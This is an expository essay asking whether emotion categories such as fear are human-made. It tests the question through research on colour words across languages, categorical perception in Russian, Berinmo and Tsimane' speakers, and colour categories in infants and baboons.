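# Must emotion categories be human-defined? Language, colour and the inner states of animals

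## What it could mean for emotion categories to be human-defined

Emotion categories are the kinds into which people sort inner states, such as fear, anger, disgust and joy. People use the same words for animals, which have no words of their own. If a mouse in a laboratory smells a cat and freezes, for example, an observer may say that it is afraid. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether the word picks out a kind of state that exists in the animal anyway, or imposes a grouping that exists only because humans have the word or the idea behind it.

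Part of that judgment rests on facts about the mouse. It has stopped moving, its heart rate has changed, and something in its brain connects the smell with the stillness. But rodents respond to threats in several ways, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett points out in *Emotions Are Real* (2012). Rats that can move freely keep away from a place where danger is uncertain, while rats that cannot escape kick bedding at the threatening object, or jump on it and bite. Calling the frozen mouse afraid groups it with the rat that keeps away, the rat that bites and the person who dreads a phone call, and the observer supplies that grouping. Barrett doubts that it exists in the animals themselves. On her website, she warns that a scientist who labels freezing "fear" commits a "mental inference fallacy" (Barrett, 2017).

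The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *Emotionless Animals?*, gives an example that helps separate the two contributions. A camera films a mouse's startle responses in a laboratory. Years later, a scientist watches the footage and ascribes fear to the mouse. The scientist's thoughts can't change what the mouse did or went through, so whatever would have been the same if nobody had watched the footage is the mouse's contribution.

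### The state, the feeling, the concept and the word

"Fear" can mean the state that makes a mouse freeze, the conscious feeling of being in that state, the concept that lets a creature group such states, or the English word. Much of the disagreement about animal emotions arises because people switch between these meanings.

Mobbs (2019), in *Viewpoints*, asked six neuroscientists how they define fear, and their answers differed. Ralph Adolphs defined it as the state inside an animal that explains its fear-related behaviour, which he treated as conceptually distinct from conscious experience. A paralysed person can still have fear despite being unable to act on a threat. For Joseph LeDoux, fear is the feeling of being afraid. He cited people with blindsight, who respond to things they report not seeing and react to threats without reporting any fear. Adolphs and LeDoux could agree on every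 measurement from the mouse and still disagree about whether it is afraid. Barrett defined fear in terms of concepts, which on her account the brain assembles from past experience to make sense of its present situation.

People can also have a concept without having a word for it. Sauter (2018), in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?*, mentions the delight of English speakers who meet the term "schadenfreude" for the first time. They already had the concept of pleasure at someone else's misfortune and lacked only a word for it. The mouse's lack of words therefore does not settle whether it has concepts.

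Four more terms help describe what an animal might still have if it had no emotion concepts. *Affect* is any state that is positive or negative for the creature in it, including states such as hunger that few people would call emotions. *Valence* is how positive or negative the state is. *Arousal* is how activated the body and behaviour are. Terror and gloom both have negative valence, but arousal is high in terror and low in gloom. *Interoception* is the brain's sensing of the state of its own body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach.

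The terms "valence" and "arousal" look less dependent on culture than "fear" and "anger" do. *The Cultural Evolution of Emotion* (Lindquist et al., 2022) reports that pleasure and arousal organise the meanings of emotion categories in all the languages compared, though the categories themselves may differ. According to Barrett, researchers can measure valence and arousal in facial muscles, the voice and the circulation, but these measurements do not show whether a person is angry or sad. As Birch argues, an animal without any emotion concept could still feel bad, so someone who denies that mice have fear need not deny that they suffer.

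### Human-named, human-selected and human-made

"Human-defined" is ambiguous. In one sense, it means only *human-named*. An oak seedling that comes up in a vegetable bed is an oak by descent, and people have contributed only the label. Every category that anyone talks about is human-defined in this sense, so saying that fear is too implies nothing about mice.

The seedling will also become a tree. Trees share real features, such as height and a woody trunk, but oaks are more closely related to daisies than to pines. A botanist interested in ancestry would group these plants differently and be equally right. "Tree" is a *human-selected* category because the similarities exist without people, but people chose to group plants by these similarities and not others. If fear is like this, the mouse can be in a state of fear with nobody watching, though another species might have no use for the category.

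Finally, the seedling is a weed, because the gardener wants beans there. No molecular or biological property makes a plant a weed. A rose bush is a weed if it grows in a vegetable patch, and even a dandelion is a flower when it is in a bouquet. The category is *human-made* because there would be plants but no weeds without people who have the concept. Barrett, who uses weeds as an example, holds that emotions become real in the same way. Changes in the body exist in nature, as plants do, and they become anger or fear when somebody with the concept makes sense of them that way.

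People invented all concepts, but that doesn't make all categories human-made, because a concept can refer to things that exist independently of people. Barrett makes this point herself with the quark, a concept that physicists made up for something they believe exists without them. For emotions, the dispute is about whether the things the concepts refer to are human-made too.

### Linguistic relativity, strong and weak

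The idea that words create categories has a history in linguistics. Linguistic relativity is the thesis that a person's language affects (the weak form) or determines (the strong form) how they think or perceive. It is usually traced to the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. In *The Status of Linguistics as a Science*, Sapir (1929) asked readers to imagine a dozen lines of different shapes. He argued that people see them as straight, crooked, curved or zigzag because the words suggest that division. Whorf used a passage from the same lecture as the epigraph to an article he wrote in 1939, and he went further a year later. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". On this view, the world reaches us as a "kaleidoscopic flux of impressions", which we organise largely through language.

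Neither Sapir nor Whorf sorted his claims into strong and weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*, the linguist Julia Penn helped popularise the distinction in 1972, long after both had died. Sapir wrote that language habits "predispose" people to certain interpretations, which is a weak claim. Whorf called the terms of the linguistic agreement "absolutely obligatory", which is a strong one, but he also thought that a linguist who knew many very different languages would be freer than other people. Whorf was writing mainly about grammar. The focus on vocabulary came later, notably from Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg, who in 1954 compared the colour terms of a language with its speakers' ability to classify colours.

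The strong form, which holds that a language determines which distinctions its speakers can draw, is easier to refute. One solid case of people drawing a distinction they have no words for counts against it, as does a case of an infant or an animal drawing one. It is also implausible as a claim about feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to doubt that cats, which have no language, experience pain, heat and hunger.

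The weak form is too vague to test as it stands, and hardly anyone denies that language has some influence on thought. To make it testable, a researcher has to name a distinction that one language forces on its speakers and another does not, then predict a difference between the two groups in some task other than speaking. Greek speakers, for instance, must choose between a word for light blue and a word for dark blue. If the two groups perform alike, that prediction has failed, though another may still succeed. A difference between the groups also needs careful interpretation. The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed that a language influences its speakers' thinking only while they prepare to speak or write it, and Sauter notes that words may influence the judgment people make after perceiving something without changing the perception itself.

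Evidence about languages alone therefore cannot decide the matter. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) used two language models to measure how the words for 196 basic concepts relate to one another within each of 81 languages, then compared these patterns between languages. The average correlation was under 0.1 in both models, where 1 would mean that two languages order the relations identically. Yet within each group of concepts the patterns matched better than they did when the researchers shuffled the labels, and words for properties, time, numbers and other sociocultural matters matched better than words for nature and motion. The languages therefore share some structure and differ in the rest, though some of the mismatch may come from the models, which received each word without a sentence around it. The study tested no human speakers, so it addresses only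 the linguistic half of the question and not the psychological half.

### The argument for a human viewpoint

Whorf's picture of a flux that language divides, together with Barrett's claim that emotions depend on concepts, gives an argument about the mouse:

1. In a continuous domain, only a vocabulary draws boundaries.
2. Emotion is a continuous domain.
3. A creature has an emotion only if it applies an emotion concept to its own state.
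4. No other animal can form emotion concepts.

Therefore, emotion words describe animals only from a human viewpoint.

Premise 1 must be read as saying that emotion categories are human-made. Read this way, it amounts to strong linguistic relativity for any domain without natural gaps. If the boundaries had existed before the words, people would only have selected or named them.

Premise 2 is compatible with the weaker view that fear is human-selected. Neighbouring points on a continuum resemble one another, so people could mark off a stretch of it as "fear" and be right about what its members share. Premise 1 is needed to conclude that the boundary would not exist without the word. Premise 2 is also open to challenge. Measurements of valence and arousal support it, but researchers have found separate circuits in animal brains for freezing, fleeing and attack, which look more like distinct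 mechanisms than a continuum. Barrett replies that three circuits for responding to danger do not amount to one circuit for fear.

Premise 3 comes from the theory of constructed emotion, Barrett's view that an emotion arises when a brain applies an emotion concept to bodily signals in context. On this view, emotions depend on concepts, but not necessarily human ones, so a crow with its own emotion concepts would have its own emotions. Premise 4 adds the link to humans. Birch thinks premise 4 is more likely true than false if emotion concepts are as abstract and as bound up with social norms as Barrett takes them to be, but finds it implausible that the existence of animal emotion should depend on the ability to form such concepts.

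The list contains two arguments, and either would be enough. Since animals have no vocabulary, premises 1 and 2 imply that the boundaries of fear come from people. Premises 3 and 4 imply that animals have no emotions of their own, regardless of the role of vocabulary. Refuting the claim about words would therefore not refute the claim about concepts. Birch reports that Barrett, in her recent work, sees no necessary link between emotion concepts and language.

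Barrett accepts the conclusion. She considers it meaningless to ask whether a growling dog is angry without saying from whose perspective. The dog may be angry from a human observer's perspective, but anger does not exist for the dog, although affect does. According to *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion* (Bliss-Moreau, 2017), most research on animals has instead assumed that emotions are conserved across species, so that people can read them in animals using their own concepts. The human-selected reading allows a position in between, in which "fear" reflects what humans find worth marking, but "the mouse is afraid" is still true or false of the mouse, as "that is a tree" is true or false of an oak.

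### Why colour is the test case

Premise 1 is about continuous domains in general, so it can be tested in one that is easier to study than emotion, and colour is the standard choice. Visible light varies continuously in wavelength, and speakers of different languages divide the range in different places. Experimenters can measure the stimuli, choose pairs of colours that are equally far apart, and test for *categorical perception*, which means telling two stimuli apart more easily when they fall in different categories than when two equally distant stimuli fall in the same one. Macaque monkeys, whose eyes have three types of colour receptor much like ours, can be shown the same colours but have no words for them.

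Sauter observes that colour researchers agree on what the colour chips they show people are, whereas emotion researchers disagree about whether a scowl expresses an inner state, sends a signal to others or is just an arrangement of facial muscles.

Whorf's own thought experiment about colour counts against premise 1. He imagined a people who could see only blue. They would have no colour terms, and the word "blue" would mean nothing to them, since they had never seen anything to contrast with it. Their vision would shape their vocabulary. Real vision might have a similar but smaller effect, if receptors and brain respond to a continuous range of wavelengths in a way that already favours some groupings over others. A domain could then be physically continuous but divided in an animal's perception, and premise 1 would be false as a general rule. Words might still create all the divisions in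 emotion, but that would need separate evidence, and no result about colour could show whether a mouse needs a concept of fear to be afraid.

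## Colour words across languages and their effect on perception

If premise 1 is true, languages with no shared history should divide the colours in unrelated ways, because only vocabulary would set the boundaries. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages and reported much more similarity than that. They concluded that the basic colour words of every language come from the same eleven categories, which English speakers call white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. They also thought that languages acquire these words in a partly fixed order, starting with one word for white and the warm colours and another for black and the cool ones.

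*World Color Survey* (Kay and Cook, 2015) describes how Berlin and Kay studied colour terms. They first interviewed each speaker to find the smallest set of simple words that person could use to name any colour, and called these basic colour terms. They then showed the speaker a board of 329 colour chips, 320 covering 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and nine running from black through grey to white. For each term, the speaker marked all the chips it covered with a grease pencil on a clear sheet, then pointed to the best example.

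Kay and Regier (2003) acknowledge in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that Berlin and Kay's sample of 20 languages was weak. Seventeen were written languages of industrialised societies. Berlin and Kay tested only one speaker of most of the languages, in the San Francisco Bay area, and all the speakers also knew English. Contact with English, or industrial life, might have produced the agreement between languages. Berlin and Kay also judged by eye whether the terms clustered, and people sometimes see clusters in points scattered at random.

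The World Color Survey, which began in 1976, was meant to answer these objections. Linguist-missionaries collected colour names in the field from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in 45 families. They interviewed an average of 24 speakers per language, including as many monolinguals as they could find. They showed each speaker 330 colour chips, one at a time in a fixed scrambled order, and asked the speaker to name each colour. The speaker then chose the best example of each term from a board showing all the chips.

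Kay and Regier used these data to test statistically for clustering across languages, rather than judging it by eye. They reduced each colour term to a single point, the average position of the chips it covered, in a colour space where distance roughly tracks how different two colours look. They then measured how far each term lay from the nearest term in every other language. To see what chance would produce, they repeated the measurement 1,000 times, each time rotating each language's terms round the hue circle by a random amount. Rotation preserves the relations between a language's own terms and disrupts only their alignment with other languages. If vocabulary alone fixed the boundaries, the real data should have resembled the rotated sets, but the real terms clustered more tightly than those in any of the 1,000 sets.

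The best examples of colour words vary even less across languages than the averages do. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, pooled the choices of all the survey's speakers. The lightest chip received 2,048 choices and the darkest 1,988. Among the coloured chips, the peaks were a yellow (752), a red (668), a green (351) and a blue (253), all close to what English speakers pick. Regier and colleagues concluded that people everywhere share six focal colours, and that borders vary because languages build their categories around different subsets of the six.

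That conclusion rests on the best-example task, which has its own problems. According to *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework*, a 2020 paper by Bevil Conway and colleagues, the survey's instructions were complex and its chips varied in saturation as well as hue. If speakers tended to pick vivid chips, their choices would be concentrated in the most vivid parts of the board. This bias would affect the clustering of colour terms less, since that uses all the chips that people named.

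### Berinmo and Tsimane'

The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour terms. They do not separate blue from green, but they do distinguish "nol" from "wor", with a border that runs through what English speakers would call yellow (The New York Times, 1999). The psychologists who studied them wanted to repeat a famous experiment that had been done with the Dani, another people of New Guinea. The Dani had only two colour terms but seemed to remember colours much as English speakers do, which suggested that memory follows universal categories rather than words. Davidoff, Davies and Roberson (1999) reported in *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe* that the Berinmo results did not support universal categories.

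Roberson, Davies and Davidoff's full study, *Color categories are not universal* (2000), found that Berinmo speakers remembered the supposedly universal focal colours no better than other colours, once the analysis allowed for a bias towards choosing certain chips. They concluded, contrary to Berlin and Kay, that a language sets the borders of its colour categories, and that the best example of each colour is just the middle of its range.

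Regier and colleagues replied with a model that derives the borders between colour categories from their best examples, rather than the reverse. It places a bell-shaped curve over each best example and gives every colour chip the name of the curve that is highest at that point. Starting from the Berinmo speakers' own best examples, the model named 90% of the chips as they did. Starting from the peaks of the World Color Survey, it matched them on 84%. Regier and colleagues adjusted the widths of five curves to fit the Berinmo data, however, which makes this result less impressive. Their comparison with Yaminahua, a language of Peru, is a better argument. Its speakers divide the colours in much the same way as Berinmo speakers, and arbitrary borders would be unlikely to recur on another continent. Even so, Berinmo speakers mark a border that English speakers do not, and Kay and Cook accept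 that a few languages in the survey break the general pattern.

Most Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, have a word close to "red", but they use a single term for green and blue, which is "shandyes" for some and "yushnyes" for others. They have no consistent word for yellow. People who believe focal colours are universal have often explained these colours with the physiologist Ewald Hering's theory that the visual system is built around two opposed pairs, red against green and blue against yellow. If Hering was right, yellow should stand out for the Tsimane' too, whether or not they have a word for it.

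Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, tested this by showing people chips that ranged from red through orange and yellow to green, and asking for the chip that was least red and least green. The 21 English speakers consistently chose yellows, while the 58 Tsimane' speakers chose from a much wider area. The Tsimane' speakers plainly understood the words for red and green, since 96% of them picked the same chip as the best red, which was also the English speakers' favourite.

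This counts against an inborn category of yellow, but it does little to support premise 1. Thirty-one of the Tsimane' speakers also spoke Spanish and consistently used its word "amarillo" for yellow. Their choices still varied about as widely as those of the monolinguals, so having the word was not enough to make yellow special. Conway and colleagues suspect that yellow's special status comes from Western schooling, which teaches children early that red, yellow, green and blue are primary colours. They also think that everyone probably has the same basic mechanisms of colour vision, and that vocabularies reflect what people want to label.

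*Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence for that last idea. The Tsimane' were less likely than others to mention colour when describing familiar objects, and they used colour words more for artificially coloured objects than for natural ones. Gibson and colleagues infer that industrialisation makes colour words more useful because it produces many objects that differ only in colour. For example, people can use colour to tell a red cup from an otherwise identical blue one, but it doesn't help them distinguish two ripe bananas.

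### How languages can agree without inborn categories

Speakers of unrelated languages could apply their colour words similarly because evolution gave them the same categories, or because they all need to describe many colours with few words and some ways of doing so work better than others. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues developed the second explanation mathematically in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018). They argue that languages compress colours into words about as efficiently as possible.

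Suppose that a speaker sees a colour and wants a listener to know which one it was. *U* stands for the colours that might be out there. *M* stands for the speaker's mental representation, which is slightly blurred, so it covers the true colour and its neighbours. *W* stands for the word. A naming system, *q*, gives the probability that a speaker with a particular representation uses a particular word. The best system is the one that minimises

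I(M;W) − βI(W;U).

*I* stands for mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one thing from another, measured in bits. The first term, I(M;W), is the system's *complexity*, or how much detail of the speaker's representation the word preserves. Finer distinctions increase complexity and take more effort to learn and use. The second term, I(W;U), is *accuracy*, or how much the listener can learn about the actual colour from the word. The number β, which is at least 1, sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. The minus sign is there because accuracy offsets complexity.

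A toy case, with two words for eight equally likely hues arranged in a ring, shows why some naming systems are better than others. In one system, each word covers four adjacent hues. A listener who guesses at random among the four hues a word covers will be wrong by 1.25 steps on average. The guess is exact a quarter of the time, and no two hues with the same name are more than three steps apart. In the other system, the words alternate round the ring, so each covers every second hue. From any hue, the four possible guesses are then 0, 2, 2 and 4 steps away, and the average error is 2 steps. Both systems have a complexity of one bit, because the speaker chooses between two equally frequent words, but the listener's guesses are closer on average in the first.

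The blur matters when accuracy is measured in bits. Suppose that the speaker's representation gives the true hue a probability of one half and each of its two neighbours a quarter. Two words that each cover a run of adjacent hues then convey about 0.59 bits about the colour. Two words that alternate from hue to hue convey nothing, because the blur spreads each word evenly over all eight hues. Whether a second word is worth having depends on β. A language with a single word for everything has zero complexity and zero accuracy, so it scores 0. The two-word system with adjacent hues scores 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 if β is 1.5, which is worse, and −0.19 if β is 2, which is better. A people with little use for colour words could therefore have few of them and still be efficient, though Gibson and colleagues found that Tsimane' naming was relatively inefficient as well.

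The ring is regular, so turning both borders by one step gives an equally good system. Efficiency explains why words cover neighbouring colours, but it can explain why unrelated languages place their words in the same regions only if colour space is uneven. It is uneven for human eyes, since some hues can be more vivid than others and some steps are easier to see. Kay and Cook describe a simulation in which artificial speakers started with no categories, only the human ability to detect small differences at each point of the spectrum. By naming colours to one another, the speakers arrived at systems that matched the World Color Survey well.

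When people pass on invented colour words, the way they divide up colours converges. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013), Jing Xu and colleagues taught participants made-up colour terms from a few examples and had them apply the terms to other colours. The next participants learned from those answers, and so on, and the systems came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. The participants already knew English colour words, but they had only two to six terms to use, so they had to divide the colours in unfamiliar ways. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier ran a similar process with neural networks. The networks converged on efficient, human-like systems when they both learned from predecessors and communicated, and less clearly when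 they did only one.

In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) found the same drift towards efficiency when two large language models passed on invented colour terms. Because the models were trained on human text, this is weaker evidence that the pattern can arise without human categories.

Efficiency probably explains only part of how languages divide colours. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, a 2017 critique, examined an earlier model that divides colour space so that similar colours share a name. The model accounts for systems of up to six categories, but languages with eleven do not divide the space as it predicts. Something else, perhaps the colours of things people care about, must shape the finer divisions.

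A boundary between colour words can depend on communication without being arbitrary. A language community may settle on a boundary that no individual was born with, while the similarities that make it useful exist in everyone's vision. Such a category is human-selected in the terms of the first section, but premise 1 requires it to be human-made.

### Do words change what people see?

None of this shows whether colour words affect perception. Berinmo and English speakers could see colours identically but name them differently. Researchers usually test for categorical perception, in which people may distinguish colours faster or more accurately when the colours belong to different categories. They first find the border between two categories, normally by having people name a series of colours, and then compare pairs that straddle the border with pairs equally far apart on one side of it. A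 difference counts as an effect of the category only if nothing else makes the straddling pairs easier.

Choosing colours that are equally far apart is difficult. Equal steps in wavelength don't all look the same size, because the receptors in the eye respond unevenly across the spectrum. Researchers therefore try to space colours by how well people can discriminate them. A common unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people can reliably detect. Many studies have instead used standard colour charts, which are only roughly evenly spaced.

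Early studies often tested memory by briefly showing participants a colour, then asking them to pick it out from a pair. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (2016) reports that English speakers did better when one colour in the pair was green and the other blue. Berinmo speakers did better when the two colours fell on either side of a border between their own categories, but not between English ones. Davidoff and Fagot (2010) report that Berinmo speakers and the Himba of southern Africa also recognised good examples of their own categories better than poor ones, regardless of what English speakers would call them.

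These results fit premise 1 less well than they seem to. A participant who sees a chip and silently says "nol" can use the word to choose between the two chips a moment later if they don't clearly remember the colour, even if it looked the same to everybody.

### Russian blues

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed an experiment that did not depend on memory. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. Winawer and colleagues made 20 blues that ran from one to the other and showed participants three squares at once, one above two. One of the lower squares was identical to the upper one, and participants pressed a key as fast as they could to show which. All three squares stayed on the screen until they answered.

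The wrong square was either two steps from the right one, which made the task hard, or four steps, which made it easy. Participants did the task in three ways: with nothing else to do, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. Rehearsing the number was meant to occupy language, while remembering the grid was equally difficult but left language free. At the end, each participant sorted the 20 blues into two groups so that the analysis could use that person's own border between them.

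After exclusions, 21 speakers of each language remained. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds for the hard comparisons.

| Second task | Russian, across border | Russian, same side | English, across border | English, same side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Spatial pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Number rehearsal | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

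Russian speakers with no second task were 124 milliseconds faster when the colours fell on different sides of their border. Remembering the grid made little difference to this advantage. Rehearsing the number removed it and produced a slight trend in the opposite direction. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, and neither group showed one in the easy comparisons.

If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened vision at the border between light and dark blue, rehearsing an eight-digit number should not have reduced the advantage there. Winawer and colleagues conclude that language was contributing while people made the decision. They can't tell whether it fed back into early visual processing or affected a later stage at which the brain settles on an answer.

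The experiment also shows that lacking a word for a difference does little to stop people from seeing it. English speakers chose correctly 96.5% of the time. When asked to sort the blues into light and dark, they put the border at 8.6 on the scale of 20, almost exactly where Russian speakers put it (8.7). English speakers can notice the difference when they want to, though their language doesn't require them to, as Russian does.

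In the hard comparisons with no second task, Russian speakers were faster across the border but also less accurate, at 87% against 93%. Part of their speed advantage might therefore have come from hurrying, which leads to more mistakes. Winawer and colleagues ran further analyses and argue that this trade-off can't explain the difference between the groups. Still, an effect of about a tenth of a second in 21 people, all living in the Boston area, is limited evidence for claims about how Russians see.

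### The right visual field

If words cause the effect, it should be stronger for colours seen on the right, because signals from the right half of the visual field go first to the left half of the brain, which handles most language processing in most people. Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2006 that people were better at distinguishing shades across the blue-green border when the colours appeared on the right. According to The Psychologist, this advantage disappeared when a verbal task distracted them, but not when a spatial one did. A year later, Gilda Drivonikou and colleagues reported similar results in *Further evidence that Whorfian effects are stronger in the right visual field*.

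In *Categorical perception of colour in the left and right visual field* (2008), Debi Roberson and colleagues tested a border between two Korean colour categories that English does not mark. Korean speakers found a target colour more easily when the border separated it from the other colours, but English speakers did not. The Korean speakers' advantage appeared on both sides of the visual field. This supports an effect of language on perception but weakens the claim that the effect occurs mainly in the right visual field.

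A computer model shows one way that colour words could affect perception, though not that human brains work this way. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026) describes networks that learned either one word for blue, as in English, or two, as in Russian. The average dissimilarity between responses to different blues was 11.9 in the "Russian" networks and 7.9 in the "English" ones. For greens, which both kinds of network had learned in the same way, the figures were almost equal.

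### The trouble with blue and green

Many of the best-known results concern the border between blue and green, where effects of language are hard to isolate. The eye has three kinds of cone, sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Cells further along the visual pathway compare the cones' signals, and one set of these cells responds to the difference between L and M. People are especially sensitive to colour differences in the part of colour space where the blue-green border lies. *The biological bases of colour categorisation*, by Siuda-Krzywicka, Boros and colleagues, explains that an apparent effect of the category there could simply be due to this high sensitivity.

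*Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) reports that category effects at the blue-green border often vanish when experimenters space the colours so that people can discriminate all neighbouring pairs equally well. In recordings of brain activity with colours matched in this way, category effects appeared only at later stages, which researchers associate with attention and decisions more than with seeing. With a lot of training, people discriminate colours faster and more accurately, but they often lose the advantage for telling apart colours on either side of the border.

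Equating the colours could also hide a real effect. If a word had permanently improved discrimination at a border, the just noticeable differences there would already be smaller, and spacing the colours to compensate would remove the effect the experimenter was looking for. But the Russian experiment is evidence against a permanent change, since rehearsing a string of digits removed the advantage.

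The objection about sensitivity also applies less to that experiment. Its blues differed mainly in lightness, and English speakers saw the same blues without showing an advantage, though uneven sensitivity in the human eye should have affected both groups. The Korean study has a similar safeguard.

The objection doesn't save premise 1 either. If the visual system is unusually sensitive between blue and green, the continuum has some structure before anybody names it. Yet most languages in the World Color Survey use a single term for green and blue. So even if vision makes one place convenient for a border, speakers may not put one there.

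### Borders that move

Aizenman and colleagues asked how stable the borders between colours are in people who do have words for the colours on both sides. They adapted a task from research on animals into a virtual-reality game. Players held a blue sword and a green one, and cubes with a coloured stripe flew towards them about once a second. They had to strike each cube with the sword that best matched its stripe. Each player made about 840 choices in a 16-minute block. From these, the researchers calculated the hue at which the player used the two swords equally often.

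The first experiment had 20 players and used seven hues at a time, with neighbouring hues 1.5 just noticeable differences apart. In some blocks, Aizenman and colleagues dropped a hue from one end and added one at the other, so that the whole range became bluer or greener. The players' border between blue and green moved about half as far as the range did. A fixed border would not have moved at all, while one set at the midpoint of the hues shown would have moved the full distance. The same happened with pink and purple, where the border does not coincide with a low-level mechanism.

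Three more experiments ruled out simple explanations. The border still moved when the researchers balanced the number of stripes from each category, so players were not just trying to use both swords equally. It also moved when the swords kept the same colours throughout and never exactly matched a stripe. It moved by a similar amount when all the hues were greens, a range that crosses no border between named categories. Aizenman and colleagues think that people combine what they see with what they expect from the colours they have seen recently. The shift may be incomplete because some hues, such as a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish, serve as fixed reference points.

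Players chose the sword that looked like the better match, but they might have kept calling the same stripes "blue" if asked. The game was also fast, which may have left little time for words to affect their choices. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that a colour word creates a fixed boundary in perception. They also suggest a more mundane reason why English and Russian speakers agreed about light and dark blue. Both groups were dividing the same 20 chips in two, and the range of chips may have led them to place the boundary in similar places.

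### How much of premise 1 survives

For people who have colour words, premise 1 is wrong about where colour boundaries come from, and the strong form of linguistic relativity is wrong about colour. Boundaries don't come from vocabulary alone, because colour vocabularies depend on the uneven shape of human colour vision and on what people need to communicate. People can also perceive a difference without having words for it, since English speakers accurately distinguished the blues that Russian names separately.

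A weaker claim still holds. Languages differ in how many colour boundaries they mark and where, and these differences can affect how quickly people make difficult comparisons, at least when nothing interferes with their use of language. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues suggest that categories may direct attention to the differences relevant to them, while perception itself stays continuous. On that view, a Russian speaker habitually attends to the boundary between two blues but sees the same blues as everyone else.

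These studies of adults can't show whether colour categories would exist without words, because every adult in them knew some colour words. Even a Tsimane' speaker with no settled name for yellow has used a word for red since childhood. Researchers therefore turned to infants and monkeys, which have no colour words.

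## Colour categories in infants and animals, which have no colour words

Infants can't follow instructions to sort colours, so psychologists measure where they look. Infants look longer at new things than at familiar ones. Suppose an infant has seen one green until the colour is familiar, and then sees that green beside either a blue or a second green. If the infant looks longer at the blue but not at the second green, it seems to treat the two greens as the same kind of thing.

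Marc Bornstein and colleagues used this method in 1976 and reported colour categories in infants of four to five months, but they spaced their colours by wavelength rather than by how different they look. In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) used the method more carefully and covered the full circle of hues. They tested 179 infants aged four to six months with 14 hues from the chart used with adults in the World Color Survey. The hues were equally light and nearly as vivid as possible. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, a later reanalysis of the data, separate groups of infants saw 13 pairs of hues, and each infant had eight trials to get used to the first hue before the second appeared.

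The infants' looking divided the circle into five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Many of the survey's languages make the same distinctions, and the hues at the centres of the infants' categories are often central to colour words too. Most of the boundaries lay close to the axes on which the visual system compares cone signals. Skelton and colleagues concluded that biology partly constrains how people categorise colour.

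The infants could probably see the differences that they ignored. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues' review notes that in another task, they noticed a coloured disc on a background from the same category. This suggests that the grouping happened in memory or attention, not in the eye. But the review also lists reasons for caution. Infants may look at a colour because it is striking or pleasant, not only because it is new. They also need much bigger colour differences than adults do, so the gap between two infant categories can be wide enough to contain both an adult boundary and a typical red. A missing preference is also taken as evidence of a category, and with 179 infants spread over 13 pairs, there were at most about 14 per pair, too few to reliably detect a weak preference. However, three studies with different sets of colours found similar categories.

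The infants may have been too old for this research to rule out the influence of culture. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, note that all of them were at least several months old and had already had substantial exposure to a culture. Infants who don't speak still hear speech, and adults choose the colours of their toys and clothes. However, the infants' categories only partly matched those of English-speaking adults, and they also resembled patterns found across the languages of non-industrialised societies, which the infants had never heard. Exposure to English therefore seems a poor explanation of the details of their categories, but it could still have helped them to form categories at all.

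Davidoff and Fagot raised further doubts in *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories* (2010). It seemed odd to them that children learn colour names so much later if the categories are in place at four months, and they noted that nobody had tested infants at a border outside the supposedly universal set, such as the Russian one between light and dark blue. They were also unconvinced by a 2008 report that category effects arise in the right half of the brain in infants and in the left half in adults. That difference would fit the idea that language takes over an existing division, but the report was based on 13 infants and three widely separated colours.

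### Early experiments with monkeys

Studies of macaques and baboons avoid the problem of cultural exposure, because these animals never learn colour words. Sandell, Gross and Bornstein reported in 1979 that macaques had colour categories much like ours. After learning to respond to one colour, the monkeys responded less readily to a new colour if it lay across a border that people draw, such as the one between blue and green.

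The stimuli were flawed. Sandell and colleagues took their colours from the Munsell chart, a standard colour chart, but they too chose them by wavelength. Davidoff and Fagot calculated that colours from the same category were 5.23 chart steps apart on average, while colours from different categories were 18.7 steps apart. Even a monkey with no colour categories would therefore find colours from different categories easier to tell apart. Some gaps between the supposed categories were wide enough to contain the whole of orange.

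Davidoff, Fagot and colleagues trained baboons to match a green and a blue from the two ends of a range. They then showed the baboons the colours in between, which the baboons had to match to one end or the other. Eight people given the same task switched from green to blue at a clear point, which was also where their name for the colour changed. The baboons showed no such boundary, and reliably matched only colours very similar to the two they had been trained on.

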